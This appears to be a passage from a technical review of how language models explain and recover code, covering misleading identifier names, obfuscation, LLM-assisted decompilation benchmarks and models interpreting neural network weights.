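All three models date from 2024, and they still recognized 84% to 88% of the implementations without the names. Neumüller and colleagues suggest that precision rose because the models could no longer mistake a method for bubble sort just because it was called "sort". Their keyword search supports this explanation. It caught 96% of the implementations by looking for typical words like "bubble" and "sort", but its precision was only 0.13 because those words also appear in many other methods.

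Most of the apparent conflict with the summaries comes from the difference in tasks. Neumüller and colleagues named the algorithm in the question, so the models only had to compare the code with a known pattern. A model writing a summary must work out the code's purpose unaided. The algorithms in their study were also textbook ones with a recognizable structure. The contest solutions are similar in this respect, and their summaries also lost little.

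The scoring differs too. Most of the Java methods do not implement the algorithm in question, so a model that relies too much on names produces many false positives and loses points for them. The summary test has no such cases, so if a class has accurate names, relying on them can only help.

Nobody has yet put both questions to the same model about the same programs, so some of the difference could come from the models or the code. Still, someone with nameless code can probably get more out of an explainer by asking "Is this a shortest-path search?" than by asking what the code is for. A list of candidate algorithms turns one open question into several that models answer better. Depending on the model, 21% to 35% of the positive answers in this study were still wrong without names, so each one needs a check. (Some of those may be real implementations that the people who labeled the dataset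 missed.)

### Wrong names can survive a correct reading

Misleading names may cause a model to give the wrong purpose for a piece of code rather than fail to find one. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, replaced the names in a function with names from an unrelated one and gave the altered code to models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. The models generally performed worse with meaningless names than with informative ones, and worse still with misleading names, when their answers often moved towards the purpose of the unrelated function. Neither special prompts nor extra training removed the effect.

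The effect was smaller when the models could infer a variable's type from the nearby code. Being able to use nearby code may also explain why misleading names did relatively little harm when models predicted outputs. In the `total_cost` version above, anyone who follows the loop sees `total += 1` and adds 1. But summarizing the function requires judging what the whole function does, and the words "total", "cost" and "price" all suggest the same wrong answer.

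A newer model made a related mistake. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 turn obfuscated JavaScript back into readable code. Some of the names hidden in the obfuscated code were plausible but wrong. Wrong names appeared in the cleaned-up code in all 8 ordinary runs with a program that simulated forces between connected points, and in all 5 with a program that searched for a path.

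Opus 4.6 had often interpreted the code correctly. In 15 of 17 runs, it used a wrong name but described the real operation in a comment beside it. For example, it kept the name `attraction` for a setting that it described in a comment as the strength of repulsion.

Telling the model to verify the names did not help. Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts on the first program, three times each, and the wrong names survived in all 12 runs. One prompt was ordinary and the other three asked for verification, including one that warned that some names might be deliberately wrong. The paper counts all 12 runs as failures of such instructions, but three of them used the ordinary prompt. The model took longer on the prompts that asked for verification, so it apparently did not just ignore them.

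Changing the task from cleaning up the code to writing a fresh implementation worked much better. In the first program, one of the two wrong names he tracked survived in 1 of 5 runs and the other in none. In the second program, no wrong names survived in any of 5 runs. Asking the model to rewrite the code with correct names was less effective, because it often added the right name but also kept the wrong one.

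The model may be treating cleaning up as translation and the hidden names as part of the original text. This is defensible, since someone investigating a program may well want the names its programmer used, even if they are odd. But a reader who takes the names as the model's own conclusions will be misled.

The evidence comes from two programs and almost entirely from one model. Guzmán Lorenzo designed the tests himself and scored the comments knowing which names were wrong. In his exploratory tests on readable code, Opus 4.6 corrected wrong names, so the problem may only occur in code that is hard to read, though that is the kind people most need help with.

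### How often models restore the original names

Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026), in *More Context, Mixed Results*, measured how well models can restore names that an obfuscator has removed. They used 51 recent Java projects and three obfuscators, which gave about 176,000 methods to test. They told the models which names were obfuscated and asked for replacements, and they varied how much of the surrounding code the models could see. These are the percentages of names that matched the original exactly:

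| Code the model could see | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-30B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Also an outline of its class | 13.5 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| The whole class | 15.8 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Also methods that call it or that it calls | 16.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |

More code helped DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models, but OLMo gained little from seeing more than the outline. Names of fields (the data a class stores) were the easiest to get right, and DeepSeek got up to 33% of them exactly right. Class names were generally much harder. Queyrut and colleagues think this is because class names refer to broader ideas that a single method rarely reveals.

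Counting only exact matches understates how useful the names are. In one example, Qwen proposed `getResource` for `getURL` and `logger` for `log`, and either would serve a reader about as well as the original. But the models had an easier job than they would in practice. When Qwen and OLMo had to find the obfuscated names themselves, exact matches fell by roughly half.

More context could even make it harder to find the obfuscated names, which in Java appear alongside readable ones from outside libraries. DeepSeek's F1 was 81% to 86% when it saw only the method and 16 to 20 points lower when it saw the whole class. Queyrut and colleagues suspect that irrelevant code lowered the score, but they did not test this. F1 was highest, at 87% to 92%, when DeepSeek chose one or two names to look up and saw only a short excerpt about them. But this approach restored 12.1% of names exactly, compared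 with 15.8% for the whole class. The most useful amount of context therefore depends on whether the task is to find obfuscated names or to replace them.

Good restored names help people understand code. Queyrut and colleagues cite a user study of VarBERT, an earlier naming model, in which comprehension scores rose from 55% to 67%. But the functions in that study had at least 75% of their variable names restored correctly, so we can learn little from it about what happens when most names are merely plausible.

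### Keep the names, strip them, or compare

Whether to keep existing names depends mainly on where they came from. If programmers chose them for their own use, it makes sense to keep them, because a summary written without them can miss much of the code's purpose. If a decompiler or another model guessed them, or if someone may have wanted to mislead readers, it is safer to remove them first. When the origin is unclear or a mistake would be serious, the explainer can describe the code with and without the names in separate conversations.

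For the misleading version of the delivery function, the explanation with names might be "adds up the prices above the discount", and the one without names "counts the values greater than v2". Running the function on [2, 5, 9] and 4 shows which is correct, because the first explanation predicts 14 and the second predicts 2.

| Result of the comparison | What to make of it |
|---|---|
| The explanations contradict each other | Run the code on an input for which they predict different outputs |
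| Only the explanation with names gives a purpose | Treat the purpose as a claim that depends on the names |
| Both give the same purpose | The explanation does not depend on the names, but it can still be wrong |

Ordinary software can consistently replace the names in code with placeholders, which should be easy to tell apart. It must keep any name that affects what the program does, such as the name of a library function or a name the program looks up while running. Comments can reveal the same information as names, so they should be removed too.

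If the explainer extracts names from obfuscated code, nobody can remove them in advance. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests having the model rewrite the cleaned-up program from scratch in a second pass. He checked that the main structure of the algorithms survived this step, but a new implementation can change details, so it is also worth running both versions on the same inputs. Replacing the names with placeholders after the first pass and then asking the model for new ones would leave the rest of the code unchanged, but he did not test this.

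A restored name should count as a hypothesis because it can be plausible but wrong, and it influences whoever reads the code next. Guzmán Lorenzo gave cleaned-up code with wrong names to fresh copies of Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, three times each. Each model noticed a problem in two of its three runs, but neither ever fixed all the names. Listing the restored names beside their old placeholders would at least let later readers know which ones to doubt.

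Rebuilding the function from its name, as NomNom does, tests whether the name fits the behaviour. This test can rule out `total_cost` for the delivery function, but it can't distinguish between `count_late` and `count_hot_days`. Evidence for either name has to come from outside the function, such as the code that calls it, the messages the program prints or the data it receives. Without such evidence, `count_above` is the better choice because a reader can confirm it from the code.

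## How the form of the code changes the explanation

Renaming doesn't change a program's structure. Other changes make code "complex", which can mean several problems with different causes and remedies. The code may be long, contain useless lines, jump from place to place, hide its data or use an unfamiliar language, or a compiler may have destroyed some of its information.

### Six ways for code to be difficult

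A long program is hard to explain because a summary must leave out most of the code, which may include the one line that matters. Useless code makes a program longer, and it can also lead an explainer to invent a purpose for lines that do nothing. Rebuild scores fell when Bashir and colleagues added such lines to game programs, but the results don't show whether the cause was the extra length or the lines' lack of purpose.

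Tangled control flow hides the order in which things happen. A common obfuscation technique, control-flow flattening, cuts a program into small pieces and puts them all in one loop, where a variable determines which piece runs next. This is the function that counts late deliveries after flattening:

```
def f1(v1, v2):
    v3, v4, s = 0, 0, 4
    while s != 0:
        if s == 4:
            s = 2 if v4 < len(v1) else 0
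        elif s == 2:
            s = 1 if v1[v4] > v2 else 3
        elif s == 1:
            v3 += 1
            s = 3
        elif s == 3:
            v4 += 1
            s = 4
    return v3
```

For [2, 5, 9] and 4, this version still returns 2 but takes 12 passes through the loop. The original clearly shows that the function looks at each element once. Here, a reader can only see that by following `s` from 4 to 2, sometimes to 1, then to 3 and back to 4. An explainer that loses track of `s` will describe a different program, and one that doesn't try to follow it can only list the branches.

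Encoded data causes trouble even when the control flow is simple:

```
status = "".join(chr(n ^ 42) for n in [70, 75, 94, 79])
```

The `^` operator combines two numbers bit by bit, and this line sets `status` to "late". To explain it correctly, a model has to do the arithmetic exactly. If it guesses a likely word instead, the explanation will sound just as convincing. There is no reason to rely on the model for the value, because running the line gives it immediately.

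An explainer may apply the rules of a familiar language to code in a less familiar one. For example, `xs[-1]` is the last element of a list in Python, but in C it reads whatever is in memory just before the array.

A patient reader can undo flattening but cannot recover information that a compiler has discarded. *Decaf* (Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz, 2026) gives the example of a list of two whole numbers and a record with two whole-number fields, which can compile to identical machine code, leaving the reader to guess which one the programmer wrote.

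### Where people and models have trouble

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science undergraduates 12 questions each. Every question showed a Python or JavaScript function and an input, and the student had to work out the output with pencil and paper. The researchers used 20 functions of fewer than 15 lines and made five versions of each. No student saw the same function twice.

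In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, members of the same group asked seven small open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, these questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two most accurate models. Both models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Version of the code | All students | Most experienced students | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
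|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.5 | 40.5 | 63.8 | 45.0 |
| Uninformative names | 38.7 | 44.0 | 64.2 | 44.0 |
| Misleading names | 38.0 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 34.2 |
| Altered control flow | 34.2 | 40.0 | 57.0 | 37.6 |
| Altered control flow and uninformative names | 31.1 | 37.5 | 56.2 | 33.0 |

Altered control flow makes code harder for both people and models to understand. The models were also slightly less accurate on flattened Python functions with more pieces, which fits the idea that they lose track of the program's state.

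Misleading names lowered the two models' scores by 11 to 12 points but the students' scores by only two. The most experienced students even did best with misleading names, scoring 55.6%, though that figure probably comes from just 27 answers. The paper calls these students experts, but they had only reported a year or more of experience. Across all students, there were about 120 answers per version, so even the drop from 40.5% to 31.1% could be due to chance.

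Students took about 140 seconds per question with the original code and roughly a minute longer with any of the obfuscated versions, while the models' reasoning generally kept getting longer as the obfuscation got heavier. On a second set of 50 functions, the questions with the longest reasoning were usually the ones the models got wrong. But for a given function and model, reasoning was not significantly longer for wrong answers than for right ones. Long reasoning therefore suggests that the code is hard for the model and that the model's explanation needs checking, but short reasoning is not evidence that the explanation is right.

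The researchers correlated each model's accuracy with the students' accuracy, question by question, to test whether models and people did worse on the same questions. The correlations were 0.30 to 0.47 for the four reasoning models and 0.02 to 0.10 for the other three. Each version of each function had only about six student answers, which limits how high any correlation could be. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but answered at most 6% of the questions correctly in any version, so a model can resemble people in which questions it does worse on while being much less accurate overall.

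The task is also an imperfect measure of understanding. One function adds up the previous three terms of a sequence, and the students had to calculate that the input 14 gives 927. One of the 12 students who saw it with its original control flow got it right, but someone could understand the function perfectly and still lack the patience for the arithmetic. The versions with altered control flow also sometimes had numbers in hexadecimal, and students gave answers like "0x0". These versions therefore combine tangled control flow with a mild form of encoded data.

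A model is thus a poor substitute for a human reader. A reasoning model could help choose which of many artifacts to test on people first, but its accuracy doesn't indicate how many people would understand them, and it may exaggerate the harm of misleading names. A more capable model would not necessarily be better for this purpose, because a model that answers all 100 questions correctly can't rank them by difficulty.

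### What a compiler discards and a decompiler restores

A compiler discards names, comments, the types that a programmer defined and much of the code's structure. When optimizing, it may also write out a loop's body several times to save jumps, copy a short function into every place that calls it, and delete code that has no effect. Many different source programs compile to the same machine code, so the realistic aim of decompilation is a readable program that behaves like the original.

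A conventional decompiler such as Ghidra, a free tool from the US National Security Agency, splits machine code into instructions and translates them into a simpler internal language. It then reconstructs loops and conditions by tracing where values come from and where jumps lead, infers basic types, and prints C-like code known as pseudo-C. Its output often contains `goto` jumps that a programmer would have avoided, and the decompiler can fail on heavily optimized or obfuscated code.

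Shypula and colleagues illustrate this with a function that splits a number into two factors. For 12 it gives 4 and 3, and for 7 it gives 7 and 1. Ghidra's decompiled version is correct, but it names the function `FUN_00101140`, uses variables like `iVar1` and contains a `goto`. LLM4Decompile, a language model trained for decompilation, produced a much shorter version. It tries 1, 2, 3 and so on as the first factor and stops once this is at least as large as the second. This version also gives 4 and 3 for 12, but it gives 3 and 2 for 7, because the model left out the check that the two factors multiply to the original number. A reader who tries the code only on 12 could conclude that it is correct.

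### How often readable code behaves differently

Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), measured how common such errors are. They first reviewed 18 methods for recovering source code with language models and sorted them by five design choices:

- whether the model is ready-made or specially trained
- whether it answers once, revises its answer after feedback, or works as an agent with tools
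- whether it does the whole job in one role or several, such as writer and reviewer
- what form of the program it reads
- what help it gets, such as similar examples or compiler errors

Published results are hard to compare because the 18 methods and four earlier evaluations use 53 different measures. Kohli and colleagues therefore tested eight methods on 500 C functions. They compiled each function for nine types of processor at five levels of optimization, with and without the names that compiled files sometimes retain, for a total of 45,000 samples.

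They distinguish code that compiles, code that a test program can also call, and code that also gives the right results. Code can compile but not be callable if the model gets the function's signature (the number and types of its inputs and outputs) wrong. The table shows the averages, and the fifth column is calculated from the two before it. A readability score above zero means that the code is easier to read than Ghidra's output.

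| Method | Input | Callable | Passes the tests | Callable functions that fail | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Pseudo-C | 64% | 58% | 9% | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | Pseudo-C | 47% | 35% | 26% | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | Pseudo-C | 53% | 33% | 38% | +0.33 |
| LLM4Decompile | Pseudo-C | 42% | 26% | 38% | +0.10 |
| DeGPT | Pseudo-C | 30% | 25% | 17% | +0.31 |
| SCCDEC | Assembly | 18% | 7% | 61% | −0.33 |
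| LLM4Decompile | Assembly | 14% | 5% | 64% | −0.47 |
| Nova | Assembly | 9% | 3% | 67% | −0.29 |

The fifth column is probably the most relevant to someone who only wants to read the code, because a wrong signature can matter less to a reader than wrong behaviour. FidelityGPT produced the most readable code, but about a quarter of its callable functions behaved differently from the original. The true share is probably higher, since tests miss some errors.

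Agent4Decompile changed the code's behaviour least often. It compiles and runs its code and repairs what fails, so it had information that the other methods lacked. But its code was hardly more readable than Ghidra's. Kohli and colleagues saw the same trade-off on a smaller scale when they gave a ready-made model, Gemma 4 31B, one round of compiler errors. The share of functions that passed the tests rose from 47% to 59%, but the gain in readability shrank by 18% because the model added defensive code to get the functions to compile. When the model reviewed its own code instead, the code became more readable, but the pass rate rose to only 51%.

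More optimization also led to more errors. Agent4Decompile's pass rate fell from 64% for unoptimized code to 54% at the highest optimization level. Removing the remaining names barely changed the pass rate (59% with them and 58% without).

The errors also depend on the original programming language. Kohli and colleagues rewrote 50 of the functions in C++, Go, Rust, Fortran and Ada, compiled them, and asked models to recover the code in the same language. After one round of feedback from the compiler, nearly all the recovered Rust compiled, but only 1% passed the tests. Most of the C++ and Rust code had the wrong function signature. The Fortran code usually ran but gave wrong results, and most of the Ada code didn't compile.

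Asking for C often worked better than asking for the program's original language. It raised the pass rate from 11% to 29% for Fortran programs, from 12% to 27% for C++, from 1% to 13% for Ada and from 1% to 10% for Rust. One likely reason is that Ghidra's output already looks like C. The test functions may also have been easier to turn back into C than ordinary Rust or Ada programs would be, because Claude Fable 5.1 had translated them from C.

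### What feedback and search can repair

Decaf, Shypula and colleagues' system, starts from Ghidra's output. A language model writes 32 candidate versions of the function, and Decaf discards those that don't compile. If a candidate compiles to the same bytes as the original, Decaf chooses it. Otherwise, a second model compares each candidate's machine code with the original's and picks the one most likely to be equivalent.

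In this rebuild check, a compiler does the rebuilding. A compiler doesn't guess what the code was supposed to do, so it can't silently correct a bad candidate the way GPT-4 did with the prime number program. Decaf also needs no test inputs to choose among candidates, which is useful for functions that can't run on their own.

Shypula and colleagues used tests only to score the results. These figures are for optimized C functions without their names. The edit distance measures how far the code is from what the programmer wrote, letter by letter, so lower is better.

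| Output | Passes the tests | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ghidra, with the missing declarations added | 80.3% | 70.7 |
| Decaf's model, one attempt | 59.1% | 59.2 |
| 32 attempts, closest machine code chosen | 81.1% | 54.8 |
| 32 attempts, chosen by the complete system | 83.9% | 55.5 |

The comparison with Ghidra is more informative than the one in the paper's summary, which sets a pass rate of 83.9% against an earlier model's 26.0%. A single rewrite of Ghidra's output made the code more like the original source but broke many functions that had been correct. The search roughly made up for that damage, so the final code passed the tests about as often as Ghidra's and was easier to read. A perfect choice among the 32 candidates would have raised the pass rate only to 88.3%, so choosing better would add little.

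The method also works with a weaker model. Choosing among 32 attempts by LLM4Decompile raised its pass rate from 24.0% to 73.5%.

For the factor function, Decaf rejected a candidate that made the same mistake with 7 as LLM4Decompile and chose a correct one. But the names in the chosen version are invented. It describes the two factors as the columns and rows of an image, though the original doesn't mention images, and it stores the variable `rows` in the field `cols` and vice versa. Neither the compiler nor the second model can detect the bad names, because the machine code doesn't preserve names.

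Decaf depends on knowing which compiler produced the original. When Shypula and colleagues recompiled the candidates with Clang instead of GCC, which had produced the originals, the pass rate was 70.5%, less than half the improvement over a single attempt that they got with GCC. For code that still had its names, the second model did worse than choosing the first model's most probable candidate. The researchers did not test obfuscated code, and they warn that malware may differ from the open-source functions in their study.

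Decompiled code that passes its tests may still not show the security flaws a reader is looking for. Shypula and colleagues compiled 148 functions with known flaws, all of which the analysis tool CodeQL had found in the source code. CodeQL found only 17.6% of the flaws in Decaf's decompiled versions and 0.8% in Ghidra's. Part of Decaf's advantage may come from adding declarations of library functions that CodeQL looks for. A human analyst might notice more than CodeQL does, but it would be unwise to treat decompiled code as safe because a tool found nothing wrong with it.

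### Preparing the code for the explainer

Someone with a compiled program can give the explainer the raw bytes, the assembly instructions, the decompiler's internal code or the finished pseudo-C. Kohli and colleagues compared all four using Gemma 4 31B and 50 C functions. These are the percentages of recovered functions that passed the tests:

| Input | Unoptimized code | Optimized code |
|---|---|---|
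| Bytes in hexadecimal | 6 | 6 |
| Ghidra's internal code (p-code) | 8 | 8 |
| Assembly | 34 | 16 |
| Pseudo-C | 50 | 44 |

Pseudo-C also worked best for the two other models tested, with assembly second. P-code did badly even though it is a step closer to C than assembly is. It breaks each instruction into several small operations, which makes the code longer, and models have probably seen much less of it than of assembly.

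Pseudo-C is therefore the sensible default, at least for programs written in C, since its advantage was much smaller for the other languages. The assembly is still worth keeping because decompilers make mistakes, as some of the failed Faultless proofs showed. Kohli and colleagues did not test giving a model both, but they did add other information, such as stored constants, the functions that the code calls and a map of its jumps. With all of it, Gemma's pass rates rose by four points. Those of another model, Qwen, rose by two points for unoptimized code and fell by four for optimized code. They call the result inconclusive.

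These tests measure recovered code rather than explanations in prose. A model that recovers a function correctly can probably also describe it, but that is an assumption. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) notes that good training data for summaries of compiled code is scarce, and that many datasets pair the machine code with the programmer's own comments, which can be terse.

Simplifying code before a model explains it makes sense whenever ordinary software can do so reliably. Such software can delete code that provably has no effect, replace an encoded string with its value and sometimes undo flattening. The advantage of pseudo-C over assembly is the best evidence for this approach, since a decompiler simplifies code by fixed rules. *ALT4Decompile* (2025) applies the same idea to assembly by grouping scattered jumps into nested loops before a model reads them. But Kohli and colleagues did not test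 removing useless code or undoing flattening, and Bashir and colleagues only added useless lines. A simplifier can also introduce errors, so its output needs to be checked against the original.

The case for splitting a long program into functions is weaker. NomNom gained little from naming functions before the functions that call them, and splitting can remove the context that shows what a function is for. A reasonable compromise is to explain small functions first and include those explanations when asking about the code that calls them, as NomNom does with names.

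Execution records are useful when the code is hard to follow but easy to run. For the flattened delivery function, a record of `v3` and `v4` after each pass would show that one steps through the list positions and the other counts, so the model would not have to track `s`. The best evidence again comes from NomNom, which got most of its correct names because it had logs of inputs and outputs, though it used the old GPT-3.5.

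Less evidence supports using line-by-line records of a run. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) includes a prompt in which a model gets code and a complete record of one run and must give an explanation with specific values. The prompt includes a warning that bugs may make the code do something other than what its names suggest. The prompt is meant to produce training data, though, and *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) also studies such records as training material. Neither paper measures whether the records make explanations of unfamiliar code more accurate. A record also covers only one run, so an explainer could describe that run perfectly and miss every branch it didn't take. Several short records from inputs that take different branches are probably better than one long record.

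## Reading neural networks from their weights

A patient reader can step through even badly tangled code, but the weights of a neural network are only tables of numbers. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and the architecture (how many units the network has and how they connect) fully determine what a network does with every input. The paper describes earlier work that trained models to predict facts about a network from its weights, mostly how it was trained and how well it would do on a test.

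Those models could predict only the properties they had learned to predict. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that an ordinary language model, GPT-6 Astra, could read a small network's weights as text and describe what the network had learned to do.

### Which experiments allowed code

Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* as a blog post on 2 November 2026. According to its subtitle, language models can "natively read & write" weights. But Astra had much more help in some experiments than in others (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*; the Chinese technology site IT之家; Goworek and colleagues).

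| Task | What Astra could use |
|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | The weights alone, in a single reply |
| Write the weights of a game-playing network | The game's rules and source code, in a single reply |
| Work out what small language models do | Python, to analyse the weights |
| Stop a language model from repeating itself | Python, practice questions and up to 50 rounds of running the model |
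| Write a network that plays Go | At most 50 runs of the network |

Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language software spaCy, called the post misleading because it treats all of this as one ability. By his count, only three experiments used raw weights with no tools. Two are at the top of the table, and the third is presumably one where Astra named the shape that a small image generator draws.

Astra also repaired a language model, though this case is not one of the three. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, often repeats itself on maths problems until it reaches its output limit. In a first batch of 96 answers, 85 reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. According to IT之家, Astra traced the loops to a particular pattern of numbers that two of the model's layers add to its internal state. Astra weakened this pattern by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The model's score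 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers cut off by the limit fell from 93% to 33%.

The edit also supported Astra's explanation that the pattern causes the loops, since weakening the pattern reduced them. But Astra needed code and test runs to find the pattern, so the result is little evidence of what it can read from the weights alone.

The edit didn't teach the model any maths either. When the MIT researchers tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, its score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Goworek and colleagues also cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that the improvement in Qwen shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token.

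### Naming the game

For the simplest reading test, the MIT researchers trained four networks to play one game each on a 10-by-10 grid. The games were Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, a 1981 game about a chicken crossing a road. The researchers pasted each network's weights into a prompt and asked Astra which game the network played. Astra had no calculator and could not run anything. Willison checked the four prompts and found them identical apart from the weights, so nothing else in them could have revealed the answer.

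Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began repeating the experiments a day after the post appeared. They gave each of the four networks to Astra three times and to Claude Opus 5.5 three times. Each model named the right game all 12 times. The team also used three small diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise. One draws circles, one triangles and one squares. Astra named the right shape all 9 times and Opus 5.5 did so 8 times.

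They then repeated the test with shuffled weights, and Astra and Opus 5.5 both did no better than chance. Shuffling rearranges the numbers within each matrix (the table of weights between one layer and the next), so their average, spread and largest values stay the same. A model that relied on these, or guessed a popular game, would have done as well as before. Both models must therefore have used the positions of the numbers.

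Shuffling the weights destroys information about both which parts of the board the network uses and how it calculates a move from them. A language model could name the game from the first kind of information alone. Flipping the signs of the first layer's weights at random could separate the two. Every weight would keep its size and position, so a reader could still see which cells matter, but the calculation would be ruined. If a model still named the right game, it could not be getting the answer from the calculation.

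Goworek and colleagues examined how much a person can see in the first layer, and trained networks on games that Astra did not already know.

### A map of the board in the first layer

Each network receives several numbers for every cell of the grid, one for each kind of object. These sets of inputs are called channels, and the prompt labels them by role, such as the agent (the player's piece), moving objects, reward targets and obstacles. If the agent is in the bottom left corner, the agent channel has a 1 for that cell. Since 32 weights connect each input to the 32 units of the first layer, a reader can measure how much the network uses that input by combining the weights into one number:

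```
size of an input = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)
```

Sean Goedecke, another critic of the MIT post, showed that a few lines of Python can calculate these sizes and draw them as a heatmap, with darker cells for larger numbers. In the agent channel, the heatmap for Breakout has a dark row at the bottom, where the paddle moves. Pong has a column, Pac-Man has the corridors of a maze, and Freeway has a vertical band up the middle. Anyone who knows the games can recognize them from these pictures.

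The pattern is a side effect of training. After each batch of play, training adjusts every weight in the first layer by roughly this amount:

```
change in weight = −(learning rate) × (input) × (error signal of the unit)
```

If an input is always 0, training never changes its weight, which keeps the small random value it started with. Breakout's paddle never leaves the bottom row, so in the agent channel the weights for the other 90 cells never change. The heatmap is therefore roughly a record of where each kind of object appeared during training. A reader can recognize the game from it without knowing how the network chooses a move.

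The first layer also contains most of the weights. In the six-channel Breakout network that Astra wrote, this layer connects 600 inputs to 32 units, using 19,200 of the network's 20,486 weights.

The weights of other networks reveal less. In Ahmed's tests, described earlier, Opus 5.5 mistook a classifier of satellite images for one of animal photos. Pixels have no labels like "agent" or "obstacle", and nearly every pixel varies from image to image, so the first layer of an image classifier probably contains no comparable map.

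### Three new games

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on Whac-A-Mole and on two games they designed, with the same grid, channels and actions as before. In the asteroid game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship on the bottom row and has to dodge its bullets. In the shooting game, the player is stuck on the middle row and uses "up" and "down" to fire at targets above and below. A shot that misses reappears on the other side of the screen and can hit the player.

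They showed Astra each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole | Nine holes in a three-by-three grid, some of them dangerous | The player whacks a mole with the action that normally does nothing |
| Asteroid | The goal is on the bottom row, and the player moves down and sideways past moving hazards | The spaceship fires the hazards |
| Shooting | The player never leaves the middle row | "Up" and "down" fire shots (missed in two of three runs), and missed shots come back |

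Astra was reading the layout rather than remembering it. The team had also trained a Whac-A-Mole network for much less time, and that network didn't use three of the nine holes. Astra listed only the other six and mistook the game for a treasure hunt. A guess based on the well-known game would have included all nine. After longer training, the network used every hole, and Astra named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs.

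Astra still got the gameplay wrong, inferring that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. Because the whacking action has the lowest bias (a constant that a network adds to an action's score), Astra inferred that the player should avoid whacking.

In one run on the shooting game, Astra inferred the rules from the layout. The player never moves up or down, yet the weights for "up" and "down" are strong and specialized, so Astra concluded that these actions must do something else. It described "a two-directional shooting gallery" and labeled this an inference, with 64% confidence. The reasoning is good, but someone who asked only once would have had a one-in-three chance of getting this answer.

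Astra's names for the games were often worse than its descriptions. It called the asteroid game Frogger three times, though its account of moving down past hazards to a moving target was almost exact. In the two runs that missed the shooting, it compared the shooting game to Asterix, another old video game. For an unfamiliar network, asking what each part of the input seems to represent is therefore better than asking for the name of the task, because a familiar name can suggest rules that the network never learned.

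The test is partly unfair to Astra, however, because the weights determine only what the player does, not how the game works. A network can learn to dodge bullets without containing any information about who fires them, so no reader could recover that fact with certainty. But the network has to choose the whacking action at the right moment, so Astra's mistake about that action is better evidence that it had not followed the network's calculation.

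### Networks that Astra wrote

Results from the opposite task, writing weights, suggest that models can read them much better. A Breakout-playing network that Astra wrote for the MIT researchers scored 517. Goworek and colleagues got scores of 514, 550 and 307 in three runs. They also asked for networks to play two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. These networks averaged 515 on the versions they were written for, while Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either. Astra had therefore worked from the rules instead of reproducing a network it had seen.

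The team then had Opus 5.5 and another copy of Astra independently translate the Breakout network into Python. They could use code to analyse the weights, but they could not run the network or simulate the game. Both found the same plan:

```
direction = which way the ball is moving
target = column where the ball will land, after any bounces
if target is left of the paddle: move left
if target is right of the paddle: move right
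```

Two of the network's units track the direction and four predict the column. The second layer moves the paddle. The network does not use the bricks at all. This explanation matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. For a trained network, there is hardly ever a known answer to check an explanation against.

Both programs matched the network's moves in every state tested. They also had the same average score as the network over 1,000 games, 502.9. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four.

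Two further tests make it unlikely that the translators wrote a sensible program from memory using the rules of Breakout, as GPT-4 did with the prime numbers. Goworek and colleagues had the same models translate three weaker networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1. The programs matched these networks in every state too, including mistakes that a program written from general knowledge would not contain. When the translators knew nothing about the game, they still produced programs that matched Astra's network on every board. Opus 5.5 even identified the ball, its trail and the paddle, though it used more tokens than when it had the rules.

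The ban on running the network was only an instruction, and nothing enforced it. Another agent later checked that the translators had obeyed.

### Why trained networks are harder

All the networks in the translation test came from language models. Their weights are unusual in two ways that make translation easier.

Most of the weights are zero (all but 815 in Astra's Breakout network), so a reader can immediately rule out most of the inputs. For example, the weights from the bricks are all zero, which proves that the network ignores the bricks. In a trained network, a reader has to work out which of the many small weights matter.

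The weights that Astra did set are also large, up to 1,000, which is why its units act as switches. Suppose a unit gives a value between 0 (off) and 1 (on), using the common sigmoid function, and compares the ball's landing column with the paddle's position:

```
written:  sigmoid(1000 × (target − paddle) − 500)
trained:  sigmoid(0.08 × (target − paddle) − 0.04)
```

The numbers in this example are made up, but 0.08 is the typical size of a weight in the trained Breakout network. If the ball will land in the paddle's column, the difference is 0, the first unit gives 0, and the second gives 0.49. If the ball will land one column to the right, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.51. An if-statement can replace the first unit. The second unit's output barely changes, and it affects the move only in combination with many other units whose outputs also change slightly.

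A Python program that spelled out all of a trained network's arithmetic would match the network on every input, but it would be no easier to read than the weights. A useful translation has to be much shorter than the network, and for many tasks a short program may not exist.

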